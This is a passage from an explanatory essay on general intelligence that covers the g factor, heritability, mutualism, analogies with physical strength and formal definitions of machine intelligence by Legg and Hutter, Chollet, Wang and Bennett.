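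Overall brain size is only modestly related to intelligence. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume accounts for about 6% of the variance in IQ. This doesn't favour any of the explanations, because a larger brain could be more efficient overall, contain more of Thomson's processes or raise the limits in the mutualism model. Richard Haier and colleagues' work on grey matter is harder to reconcile with a single cause. They found that the brain regions associated with g depended partly on the test battery, even though broad batteries produce almost identical g factors.

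### Genes

Heritability is the share of the differences among people that genetic differences account for. Van der Maas and colleagues cite twin studies that put it between 50% and 80% for intelligence. It increases with age. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) estimated it at 41% at age nine and 66% at age seventeen, using data on 11,000 pairs of twins.

Genome studies have found hundreds of genetic variants associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect. Many of them affect several abilities. Javier de la Fuente and colleagues (2021) analysed seven cognitive tests from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and found that one genetic factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance in a test on average, ranging from 9% to 95% across the tests.

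A common cause would produce such sharing, but the rival explanations also predict it. In the mutualism model, genes that raise the limit for memory also raise vocabulary, because the two abilities help each other grow over the years. Heritability increases with age in the model because the limits have little influence until growth slows. The model does not so easily explain why tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. To reproduce this finding, van der Maas and colleagues had to assume that the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, and they admit that this undermines the idea of the model.

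The large number of genetic variants does not rule out a common cause either. A reader commenting on dynomight's *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (2021) compares g to temperature. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all warm an object, and the heat has the same effects whatever its source. If g works like this, every variant that acts through it should affect scores on each test in proportion to that test's g loading, which geneticists can check.

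Sarraf and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of g. One is a real cause associated mainly with fluid ability, and the other is a weaker by-product of many separate influences, associated mainly with crystallised ability. They combined four genetically informed studies and found that genes had stronger direct effects on tests of crystallised ability than on tests of fluid ability.

### Other animals

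In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five different learning tasks, and a single factor explained 38% of the variance in their performance. Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed the wider evidence in 2017 and found signs of a general factor in several rodents and primates. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* has since extended this evidence to a bird. Schooling and language cannot fully explain the positive manifold, because mice and pigeons have neither.

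The evidence from animals is less solid than that from humans. Samples are often small, and an animal that is hungrier or less timid than others may do better on every task for that reason alone. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees on a broad battery of tests in 2010, they found no general factor. Even a clear general factor in animals would not show what causes it, since animals' abilities could also overlap or help each other grow.

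### Does one ability help another develop?

Mutualism could explain why tests in early childhood predict later scores only weakly. In the model, a child's starting levels and speed of growth do not affect the final levels. But van der Maas and colleagues got the same pattern when they simulated a common cause with the same growth equation.

A better test is whether g becomes stronger as children grow. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) used data on 5,200 people aged from two and a half to ninety. The strength of g increased only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of that increase came from differences in the number of subtests at each age. This result counts against mutualism but doesn't rule it out. If M is 0.065 rather than 0.05, the simulated correlations reach full strength before the abilities have grown much, so a study that starts at two and a half could miss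 the change.

Researchers have also followed children to see whether one ability predicts later growth in another. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times on fluid ability and associative learning (learning to connect pieces of information). They concluded that each ability strengthened the other. Sorjonen, Melin and Melin could not obtain the original data for *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (2026), so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models to them.

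- The original kind of model showed associative learning predicting later fluid ability, but the reverse effect was not statistically significant.
- Two models that ran time backwards implied that each ability reduced the other's growth.
- A model of change found no effect in either direction.
- A model in which neither ability influenced the other also fitted well.

All five models fitted the data closely, so the study cannot show whether the abilities helped each other or only shared causes. It therefore neither supports nor refutes mutualism. Sorjonen and colleagues raise a similar objection to a well-known 2017 study by Rogier Kievit and colleagues, which reported that vocabulary and reasoning helped each other develop in adolescents and young adults.

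As with the adults whom Schmiedek and colleagues tested repeatedly, patterns across children may not hold within each child. *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of Greek-speaking children. In one, five- to seven-year-olds had 30 sessions of attention training, and their abilities were much less correlated within a child over time than across children. In another, the children who improved broadly one year were not the ones who did so the next. These findings are a problem for the idea that g drives development, but they don't show that mutualism is right, because it also requires abilities to be linked within each child.

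### Why training could help to decide

The evidence counts heavily against a single ability that people use in every test, and against Thomson's purely random sampling. It cannot yet distinguish a shared property such as neural efficiency from overlapping processes or mutual growth, and more than one of these may contribute. Kovacs and Conway accept that mutualism and white matter may contribute to g, and van der Maas and colleagues think a full explanation may need parts of several theories.

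Training is a more direct test because researchers can change one ability and see whether others follow. Kovacs and Conway doubt that learning in one domain does much to improve abilities in distant ones, and suggest that mutualism explains clusters of related skills better than it explains g. However, training might transfer little even if mutualism were entirely true. In the simulation with 16 abilities, a lasting gain of one standard deviation in one ability would eventually raise each of the others by only about a sixth of a standard deviation, although the abilities correlate at 0.5. A small or short training study could easily miss an effect of that size.

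## Is intelligence general in the way physical strength is?

Physical strength raises the same questions in a simpler form. People with strong hands tend to have strong legs, and researchers can ask why this is so and whether training the hands also strengthens the legs.

The blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence to physical strength in the Astral Codex Ten post *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He is defending the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems become good enough at designing AI to keep improving themselves, and wants to show that this idea doesn't treat intelligence as a mysterious essence.

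### Strength as a bundle of correlations

Alexander sees concepts as bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims: Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, boxing and wrestling, and he has a firmer grip. These claims will probably all be true or all be false, so one word can replace the list. The word has limits, because Tyson might win at boxing while Arnold Schwarzenegger lifts more, and then neither man is simply stronger. If arm strength didn't correlate with grip strength, and neither correlated with winning fights, "strength" would be a worthless concept.

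Alexander treats intelligence in the same way. Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, but it may be impossible to say whether he was more intelligent than Beethoven. To show that intelligence and strength are about equally useful concepts, Alexander notes that scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, an American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, while grip strength in the two hands correlates at 0.76.

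### A hand and a leg

The figure for strength overstates how general strength is, because squeezing with the left hand and with the right are the same task. The mental equivalent would be two versions of one vocabulary test. Comparing two school subjects is more like comparing the strength of two different parts of the body.

Bohannon (2023) combined 17 studies and found an overall correlation of 0.64 between grip strength and knee extension strength, which is measured by straightening the leg against resistance. The correlation varied a good deal between studies, and he concluded that neither measure can substitute for the other. *Factors associated with muscle strength in 10–16-year-old trained male children and adolescents* cites lower correlations for healthy females: 0.50 between grip and back strength, and 0.53 between grip strength and the strength of the muscles at the front of the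 thigh. In a study of 764 older people, cited in *Knee extension strength and handgrip strength are important predictors*, grip and knee extension strength shared 17% of their variance after the researchers adjusted for sex and age, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41.

The adjustment matters because a mixed sample can inflate a correlation. Suppose that grip and leg strength correlate 0.4 among women and 0.4 among men, and that the average man is two standard deviations stronger than the average woman on both. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average for each sex is one standard deviation from the overall average. This adds 1 to the variance of each score, which was 1 before. It also adds 1 to the covariance, which measures how much the two scores vary together and was 0.4 before. The correlation becomes:

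(0.4 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.7

Mixing ages has the same effect, because small children are weak in every muscle group. This may help explain why one study of children, adolescents and young adults found correlations of 0.73 to 0.89 between grip strength and the combined strength of three other muscle groups. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people with others their own age, so adjusted strength figures are the fairer comparison.

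The SAT figure of 0.72 is also high. Geçici and colleagues' pooled data gave a correlation of about 0.47 between language and mathematics. With better figures for both, different kinds of strength correlate about as strongly as different school subjects do. This supports Alexander's conclusion, though with correlations of roughly 0.5 instead of 0.75.

His comparison of species is less informative. He points out that humans are better than chimps, cows and fish at both halves of the SAT. But in a sample that mixed people with fish, verbal and mathematical scores would correlate almost perfectly even if they were unrelated among people.

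### Batteries of physical and mental tests

In 2021 dynomight compared whole batteries of tests, using three physical and four mental ones.

| Battery | People tested |
|---|---|
| Physical | 283 male and 336 female college students in Michigan |
| Physical | 105 students at two private girls' schools in Sydney |
| Physical | 330 Malaysian students aged 12 to 15 |
| Mental | 12,813 members of the US armed forces |
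| Mental | A representative sample of 365 Scots |
| Mental | 111 Boston adults aged 18 to 60 |
| Mental | 688 students from colleges around the US |

In both the mental and the physical test batteries, almost all the tests correlated positively, and similar tests correlated most strongly. In the Michigan study, people with a stronger grip tended to run the 75-yard dash faster, even though heavy muscles might be expected to slow a runner down. The mental correlations were somewhat higher than the physical ones, but dynomight warns against making much of this because the people who took the mental tests were more varied.

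The essay also examines how well one number can summarise a battery of tests. If we plot each person as a point, with one dimension for each test, a general factor should produce a cloud of points shaped like a cigar, long in one direction and equally thick in all the others. For three of the military tests (paragraph comprehension, word knowledge and general science), the cloud's relative lengths along its three axes were 0.890, 0.362 and 0.279. The two shorter lengths are not quite equal, so dynomight calls the cigar a decent but imperfect description.

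In the comments, Radford Neal objected that the cigar is the right shape only if every test contains the same amount of noise, meaning anything that affects that test alone. There is no reason to expect that. In the earlier worked example, vocabulary, matrices and rotation fitted a single factor perfectly, but their specific parts made up 36%, 51% and 64% of the variance. The lengths for that cloud would be 0.81, 0.44 and 0.38, so the cigar method would count a perfect fit as imperfect. Neal is right, and dynomight clarified the essay in response. The mistake makes the method understate how well a general factor fits, but it doesn't affect the correlations themselves.

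### Separate kinds of strength

Like mental abilities, physical abilities form clusters. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Edwin Fleishman used factor analysis on fitness tests taken by US Navy recruits and distinguished four kinds of strength:

- static strength, for gripping or pushing something that hardly moves
- explosive strength, for jumping or throwing
- dynamic strength, for moving one's own body repeatedly, as in pull-ups
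- trunk strength, for exercises such as leg raises

As with Thurstone's primary mental abilities, this doesn't rule out a general factor, because tests of different kinds of strength can still correlate.

Franklin Henry argued that motor skills are highly specific. He found that people's speed in reacting to a signal was almost unrelated to how fast they then moved their arm. In 1961 J. C. Bachman tested 320 people on two balancing tasks, a tilting platform and a free-standing ladder, and found correlations close to zero between them. Mental tests are rarely so weakly related. Even tracing a path through a grid of dots, which was near the bottom of Johnson and colleagues' list, had a g loading of 0.31. So if "athleticism" includes balance and coordination, it is probably less general than intelligence, though strength seems about equally general.

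### Trade-offs among decathletes

The decathlon is a useful test because each athlete competes in ten events, some of which seem to need opposite kinds of body. Sprinters benefit from muscle fibres that contract fast but tire quickly, while distance runners benefit from fibres that contract more slowly but tire less easily.

In 2002 Raoul Van Damme and colleagues analysed the results of 600 world-class decathletes. To their surprise, performance in every pair of events correlated positively. They suspected that differences in overall ability were hiding trade-offs between events, so they looked at the 133 athletes who had scored more than 8,000 points. Among these athletes, speed over 100 metres correlated negatively (−0.21) with speed over 1,500 metres. Across all 600, after adjustment for overall ability, good shot-putters tended to be poor at 1,500 metres.

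Walker and Caddigan (2015), in *Performance trade-offs and individual quality in decathletes*, object that selecting top performers produces a negative correlation even where no trade-off exists. A slow sprinter can reach 8,000 points only by doing well in other events, so the slow sprinters in the sample are unusually good at something else. Their simulations showed that Van Damme's adjustment for overall ability was also unreliable.

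Walker and Caddigan collected the personal bests of 611 American college decathletes and found that all 45 correlations between events were positive, ranging from 0.2 to 0.84. With a better method of adjusting for overall quality, the correlation between performance over 100 metres and over 1,500 metres was only −0.07. They estimated that changing an athlete's body to make him 42.7 seconds faster over 1,500 metres would make him 0.064 seconds slower over 100 metres.

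In the unadjusted correlations, the events form groups, much as mental tests do. *Predicting high-performance decathlon career best* describes a study by Cox and Dunn in which the shorter runs clustered with the long jump, the throws with the pole vault, and the high jump with the 1,500 metres. Running also draws on more than one ability. *Estimation of factors contributing to level differences in Japanese university decathlon athletes* notes that most studies separate the 100 metres, which needs leg strength and rapid force, from the 1,500 metres, which mainly needs endurance. Even so, performances in the two events had a correlation of 0.46 among the Brazilian decathletes in *The Influence of the ACTN3 R577X Genotype on Performance*.

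None of this shows that a single cause makes some people better athletes. Walker simulated ten events in which one physical trait helped with the first five, another helped with the last five, and a third influence, such as training, helped slightly with six. None of the three affected all ten events, but the analysis still produced a general factor on which every event had a positive loading. Godfrey Thomson made the same point about mental tests in 1916.

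### What training one muscle does for the others

Different measures of physical strength correlate across people, but the gains from training transfer only narrowly. Exercising one arm or leg does strengthen the opposite one. Joanne Munn and colleagues pooled trials of this effect in 2004 and found that the untrained limb gained about 8% in strength, roughly a third as much as the trained one. Researchers mostly attribute this to the nervous system, since the resting muscle hardly grows. But this transfer is between two limbs performing the same task, and nobody expects curling a dumbbell to strengthen the legs.

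Training can improve one exercise much more than another that uses the same muscles. In a 1986 study by Olga Rutherford and David Jones, people trained for 12 weeks by lifting weights with their legs. The weight they could lift more than doubled, but the force their thighs could exert against a fixed resistance rose by no more than about a fifth. Much of their improvement was skill at that particular exercise.

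Strength in different parts of the body can correlate without transferring because it has shared causes. Alexander lists several, including age, health, testosterone and an interest in sport. A dumbbell curl doesn't change these causes, but changing one of them can affect strength in many muscles. In 1996 Shalender Bhasin and colleagues gave healthy men large doses of testosterone for ten weeks. Even those who did no exercise became stronger at both the bench press, which works the chest and arms, and the squat, which works the legs.

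Alexander's list of causes of intelligence also includes health and age. If good general health were the main reason mental abilities correlate, stronger people should do better on mental tests. *Cardiovascular fitness is associated with cognition in young adulthood* (2009) used data on 1.2 million Swedish men who enlisted for military service at 18. Cardiovascular fitness, measured on an exercise bicycle, had a modest positive association with intelligence, but muscle strength had none. So at least among young men, whatever makes someone strong overall does not also make them good at many mental tasks.

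### Newtons and IQ points

Strength seems easier to measure than intelligence because force has a unit, the newton, and a true zero. A grip of 600 newtons is twice as strong as a grip of 300, but IQ scores can't be compared this way. Researchers can also measure small groups of muscles separately, but they have no agreed list of the basic parts of intelligence.

Much of this advantage disappears when the question is how strong someone is in general. *Muscle strength in adolescent men and risk of cardiovascular disease events* (Timpka, Petersson and colleagues, 2014) used tests of 38,588 Swedish conscripts, who had sat in a specially built "muscle chair" fitted with force gauges.

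| Test | Average (newtons) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hand grip | 608 | 98 |
| Knee extension | 533 | 103 |
| Elbow flexion | 370 | 79 |

To measure general strength, the researchers converted each result into standard deviations from the average and took the mean of the three. A man with a grip of 706 newtons, a knee extension of 636 and an elbow flexion of 370 would be one standard deviation above average on the first two tests and exactly average on the third, so his general strength would be (1 + 1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.67. Like an IQ, this number describes how he compares with other people, and it would change if the researchers chose different tests or weighted them differently. Adding up the newtons would still make the result depend on the researchers' choices, because the force at a strap also depends on how far the strap is from the joint.

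### Where the analogy breaks down

Strength can sometimes lead to more strength. Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a very strong person can open it. Whoever opens it can take the steroids and become even stronger. He admits that the example isn't very interesting, but uses it to show that an intelligence explosion isn't mystical. He thinks humans have already had some intelligence explosions, for instance when they invented writing, which let them learn from one another's records.

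But the example also shows how the two abilities differ. People used intelligence, not strength, to develop steroids and to invent jacks, cranes and forklifts, which lift more than any human can. Intelligence also includes the ability to learn new skills, such as a language or a branch of mathematics. Muscles can grow, but when a weightlifter learns a new lift, most of the learning takes place in the nervous system. So strength is a good analogy for general intelligence as psychologists use the term, meaning a pattern of correlations across people, but a poor one for general intelligence as the capacity to learn.

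The comparison with strength is also a poor guide to how intelligent a machine could become. Julian Togelius's *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity* (2023) discusses a parody paper that mocks arguments against superintelligent machines by turning them into arguments against very large machines. Togelius, an AI researcher, finds the jokes clever but says they work only if intelligence is like mass, which has a simple definition and no upper limit. He suggests that intelligence might instead resemble speed, which needs a direction, because a person travelling north can't also be travelling south. Or it might resemble colour, a mixture of several components that each have a maximum. He doesn't claim to know which analogy is best, and doubts that anyone can without a better definition of intelligence.

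### The parody and its replies

*There is no such thing as strength*, a parody posted on an internet forum, takes common arguments against the existence of intelligence and race and applies them to strength. Among other things, it argues that nobody can define strength exactly, that some people run well but lift badly, and that tests of strength depend on culture. The author's point is that strength could still exist even if all this were true.

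One argument is that strength varies far more within the "strong" and "weak" groups than between them. A commenter doubted this and bet that if we separated people who can lift 60 kilograms above their heads from those who can't, many measures of strength would differ more between the groups than within them. The author bet the opposite, and a calculation supports the author. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and we divide people into a stronger and a weaker half by one lift. The difference between the halves then accounts for about 64% of the variance in that lift. On a second test that correlates 0.5 with the first, it accounts for only 0.64 × 0.5², or 16%, so 84% of the variance is within the halves. The premise is true for most pairs of strength tests, but the word "strong" is still useful, because a random member of the stronger half would beat a random member of the weaker half on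 the second test about 73% of the time.

Other replies show that some of the arguments are truer than the parody suggests. One commenter writes that huge male powerlifters often do worse than tiny female weightlifters at the snatch, a lift that takes the bar from the floor to overhead in one movement. Most powerlifters never train it. Commenters offer no data for this, but it fits the evidence on how specific strength training is. The same commenter agrees that the simple idea of strength works well for comparing athletes with the general public. It is a much poorer guide to how specialists compare with one another, because they have trained for different things.

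If cultural differences led people in two countries to approach a lifting test differently, strength would still exist, but the test might not compare the two countries fairly. This problem, a lack of measurement invariance, can undermine particular comparisons of IQ scores without showing that intelligence is unreal.

One commenter defines strength as "the ability to produce force against external resistance" and points out that force can be measured fairly directly. This answers the complaint that nobody can define strength, but it doesn't explain why people who are good at one kind of lift tend to be good at others. Similarly, defining intelligence as the ability to solve problems doesn't explain why people who are good at one kind of problem tend to be good at others.

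Perhaps the best reply is that a dumbbell test can't rank an ant, a zebra and an excavator, because an ant and a zebra can't hold dumbbells. But the turning force at a single joint can be compared across all three. The commenter thinks intelligence must also have such simple components, though nobody yet knows what they are. Until someone finds them, an intelligence test designed for people may be as hard to apply to a machine as a dumbbell test is to a zebra.

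## Can intelligence be defined without using humans as the standard?

An IQ score ranks people against other people, so it means little for a dog or a chess program. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to find an absolute measure that would apply to anything that acts. They informally defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then turned that definition into a formula that doesn't mention humans. Other researchers have since proposed definitions based on learning or adaptation. All of these definitions still require someone to decide which tasks count, or how much weight each one gets.

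### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that acts, and an environment as anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a machine tosses two coins, and the agent wins them if it correctly guesses the number of heads. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change strategy. Like a dog's treats, the rewards show an agent what to do even if it doesn't understand language.

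The formula adds up the agent's results in all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
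- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ is the agent's universal intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but that would be a wrong answer on an IQ test. An agent that uses Occam's razor expects simple patterns and will usually do well in simple environments, so this weighting raises its score.

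Suppose the only environments are three games. A specialist plays the first perfectly and earns nothing in the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 in each.

| Game | K | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |

The specialist scores 0.25. The generalist scores 0.6 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.244, and narrowly loses because game A has more weight than the other two together. Real specialists usually score much lower. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, would score very low because describing chess takes a fairly long program and Deep Blue can't do anything else.

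Legg and Hutter did not know whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the senses.

The formula measures performance. An agent that learns quickly collects more reward than one that learns slowly, but an agent that already has the right answers does at least as well. Legg and Hutter accept this, and would still call a machine intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table.

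Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, because no system with finite resources could be good at everything a computer can simulate. This is a problem for anyone trying to build a system with the highest possible score, but a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top.

### The reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A program for chess is long in most languages, but would be a single word in a language with a built-in chess command. To give K a definite value, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and, in effect, has its own language.

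Suppose that on a different reference machine, K for game A is 4 instead of 2, and K for the other two games stays the same. Game A's weight and the specialist's score both fall to 0.0625. The generalist now scores 0.6 × (0.0625 + 0.125 + 0.03125), or about 0.131, so it ranks above the specialist even though neither agent has changed.

When K measures the complexity of data, the choice of reference machine often matters little. Any reference machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program. A 20-bit translation program makes almost no difference for a file whose shortest program is a million bits long. But in Legg and Hutter's formula K is an exponent, so a 20-bit change in K can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

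Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious this problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. For the agent that does nothing, such a machine gives most of the weight to a world that rewards doing nothing and permanently ends all rewards after any other action. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score if it uses the same reference machine as the test, but it can score close to the minimum if the machines differ. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

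Probably nobody would choose such a strange machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. However, it is hard to say which machines are simple or natural. Markus Müller tried to work this out from how easily machines can simulate one another, but the calculation had no solution.

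Another suggestion is to allow only machines with short translators to and from some ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter object that someone still has to choose the ordinary machine. Short translators also don't rule out every bad choice. For example, a machine can make AIXI stick to one fixed behaviour unless AIXI expects less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, and still need only about ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. The translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the behaviour is as simple as doing nothing.

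These proofs use machines designed to give absurd results, so they don't show that rankings would differ much between sensible machines. Agents with very different abilities might rank in the same order on every sensible machine. But the mathematics doesn't determine which machines are sensible, so people have to decide.

The preference for simple environments is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects using Occam's razor to justify this preference. Under these weights, familiar situations hardly count. A program that simulated a hospital would be enormously long, so an agent's ability to run one would add almost nothing to its score.

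Another option is to choose the weights openly. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose dropping the word "intelligence" and measuring generality, which they define as a model's average performance over a distribution of tasks. This has the same structure as Legg and Hutter's formula, except that the tester chooses how much each task counts. Dhar and colleagues see it as an advantage that the tasks can change as people find new uses for AI. They ask for a diverse and representative sample of tasks, which leaves open what the sample should represent.

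### Why nobody can compute the score

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate universal intelligence exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest for an environment, we would have to check what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all the ones that do. The sum also has infinitely many terms.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) explain that a computer can only approach the true value, which makes it hard to build a practical test. One solution is to replace Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a measure that also includes running time, so a short program that takes a billion years to run no longer counts as simple. A computer can, in principle, calculate this measure.

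José Hernández-Orallo used such a measure in the C-Test, a test of finding the missing letters in a series. Legg and Hutter give the example of a, d, g, j, which continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12, because it alternates between two patterns, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other forwards two letters at a time. In every question, one answer has a much simpler explanation than the others, which makes the choice of reference machine less important. People's results on the test looked reasonable. But the C-Test only tests prediction, and Legg and Hutter think a test of intelligence should also require action.

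In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a practical, interactive test of universal intelligence. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still have an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The environments become more complex when the subject does well and simpler when it does badly, so the same test can suit very different subjects. Acting at random earns zero on average. The test does not produce Legg and Hutter's score, and its result still depends on a reference machine.

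Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2011 and found that people scored about the same as Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm. This is probably because small, abstract environments leave out most of what people are good at, rather than because Q-learning is as intelligent as a person.

### Chollet's definition

In 2019 OpenAI Five, a program trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, beat some of the world's best players at the video game Dota 2. When the public was allowed to play against it, much weaker players found reliable ways to beat it within days. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet uses this example to argue that developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough practice or built-in knowledge. He therefore defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill.

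Leaving out some technical details, each task contributes the following to a system's intelligence:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Skill is how well the system performs after training. Chollet measures priors, experience and generalisation difficulty relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough.

- **Priors** are the part of the solution that the system already contains before it starts to learn.
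- **Experience** is the new and relevant information that the system receives in training. Repeating a lesson doesn't count for a learner who has already absorbed it, but it does for one who hasn't.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the part of the solution that the system can't get from its priors or from the simplest program that fits the training examples.
- **Scope** is the set of tasks over which one averages the results. Each task has a value, which represents how much we care about it.

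Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of these. A task is difficult in this sense if the simplest rule that fits the examples isn't enough for new cases. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is that numbers above zero are "true". If the next number is −0.1 and the correct answer is "true", this rule fails. A longer program that copies the answer for the nearest known number succeeds, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

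Suppose two learners take up an unfamiliar card game and end up equally good at it, but one needs ten rounds of practice and the other needs a hundred. If the value of the game is 1, their scores might be as follows.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Priors | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Contribution to intelligence | 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.4 |

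A test of skill after training would show no difference between the two players, but on this task the fast learner is twice as intelligent. If a programmer wrote a complete solution into a third player, its generalisation difficulty would be zero, and so would its score. Chollet says such a program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write a proof. The enormous table of answers that Legg and Hutter were willing to call intelligent would score close to zero for the same reason.

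Chollet openly uses a human standard. He thinks the value of a task is subjective and that, for now, we can meaningfully assess only tasks relevant to humans. He also thinks a fair comparison needs systems with similar priors, and he designed his ARC tests accordingly. Goldfeder and colleagues call his definition inconsistent because he describes human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense". Their objection is mainly to the word "general", and his measure would work equally well under another name.

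A more serious problem is that Chollet's definition depends on the choice of programming language, just as Legg and Hutter's does. Gurevich (2024) gives an example in *On a measure of intelligence*. Generalisation difficulty, which ranges from 0 to 1, is one program length divided by another. If the lengths are 1 and 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the lengths become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty of the same task rises to almost 1.

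Gurevich accepts that one could choose a language with as little built-in knowledge as possible. But no program can calculate these lengths, or even estimate them to within a fixed margin of error. He concludes that the mathematics is useful as inspiration, and that the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency doesn't depend on it. Chollet says that his definition is one of many valid ones and is meant to guide research.

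Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant about the definition. Valiant wondered what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to, since people use "intelligence" for a broad range of things that no single model is likely to capture.

### Wang's definition

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A driver lost in a strange city, for example, doesn't know the roads and has to choose a turning before the lights change. Intelligence, in Wang's sense, is the capacity to act despite such limits and to improve with experience. A program that sorts a list doesn't need intelligence, because it has all the necessary information and follows the same steps every time.

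Wang wants a definition that stays close to the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" but doesn't rule out animals or machines. His definition excludes sorting programs, which most people wouldn't call intelligent either. It also excludes AIXI, which has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure but needs unlimited computing power.

Legg and Hutter had already objected to including limited resources in the definition. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against measuring intelligence relative to brain size, but Wang doesn't do that. Under his definition, the rat and the human are both intelligent because they cope with limited knowledge and resources.

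Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, separates a system's score at a given time, S(t), from the rate at which the score changes, S′(t). Suppose one program scores 90 every week, while another starts at 10 and gains three points a week, reaching 40 after ten weeks. Wang would call the first program more skilled at that point because its score is higher, and the second more intelligent because its score is rising faster.

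Chollet thinks that people often confuse skill with speed of learning because humans start life with similar abilities, so those who know more at a given age have usually learned faster. Computers can start with very different abilities, so their scores are poor evidence of how fast they learn. Measuring how much their scores improve isn't enough either, because a gain from 10 to 40 may be much easier than a gain from 60 to 90. Chollet's formula tries to provide a way to compare the difficulty of different gains.

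*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in defining intelligence, partly because we judge animals and human experts by what they can do. This seems to fit ordinary usage, since we call a great surgeon brilliant without asking how much practice they needed.

Wang's definition doesn't list any tasks, but any test of it has to use particular problems, and Wang admits that choosing them always introduces bias. He concludes that no single test can settle which system is more intelligent. Problems designed for humans can be especially misleading. He thinks it would be pointless to use them to test the intelligence of a robot with completely different senses and limbs from ours.

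### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, thinks that Legg, Hutter and Chollet all mistakenly treat intelligence as a property of software. A program can't do anything without hardware, and whether it succeeds also depends on its environment, including the people who judge the result. Changing the hardware or the environment can therefore make a successful program fail.

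Bennett therefore compares whole systems, including their bodies. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, plus some that the other can't. This comparison can cover learning as well as performance if the tasks set limits on learning, for example by requiring a robot to learn a game from ten examples on one battery charge.

He also doubts that the simplest explanation always generalises best. In his experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the least restrictive rule instead of the simplest one improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500%. Binary arithmetic is a narrow test, but the result is a reason to question Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor in their weights.

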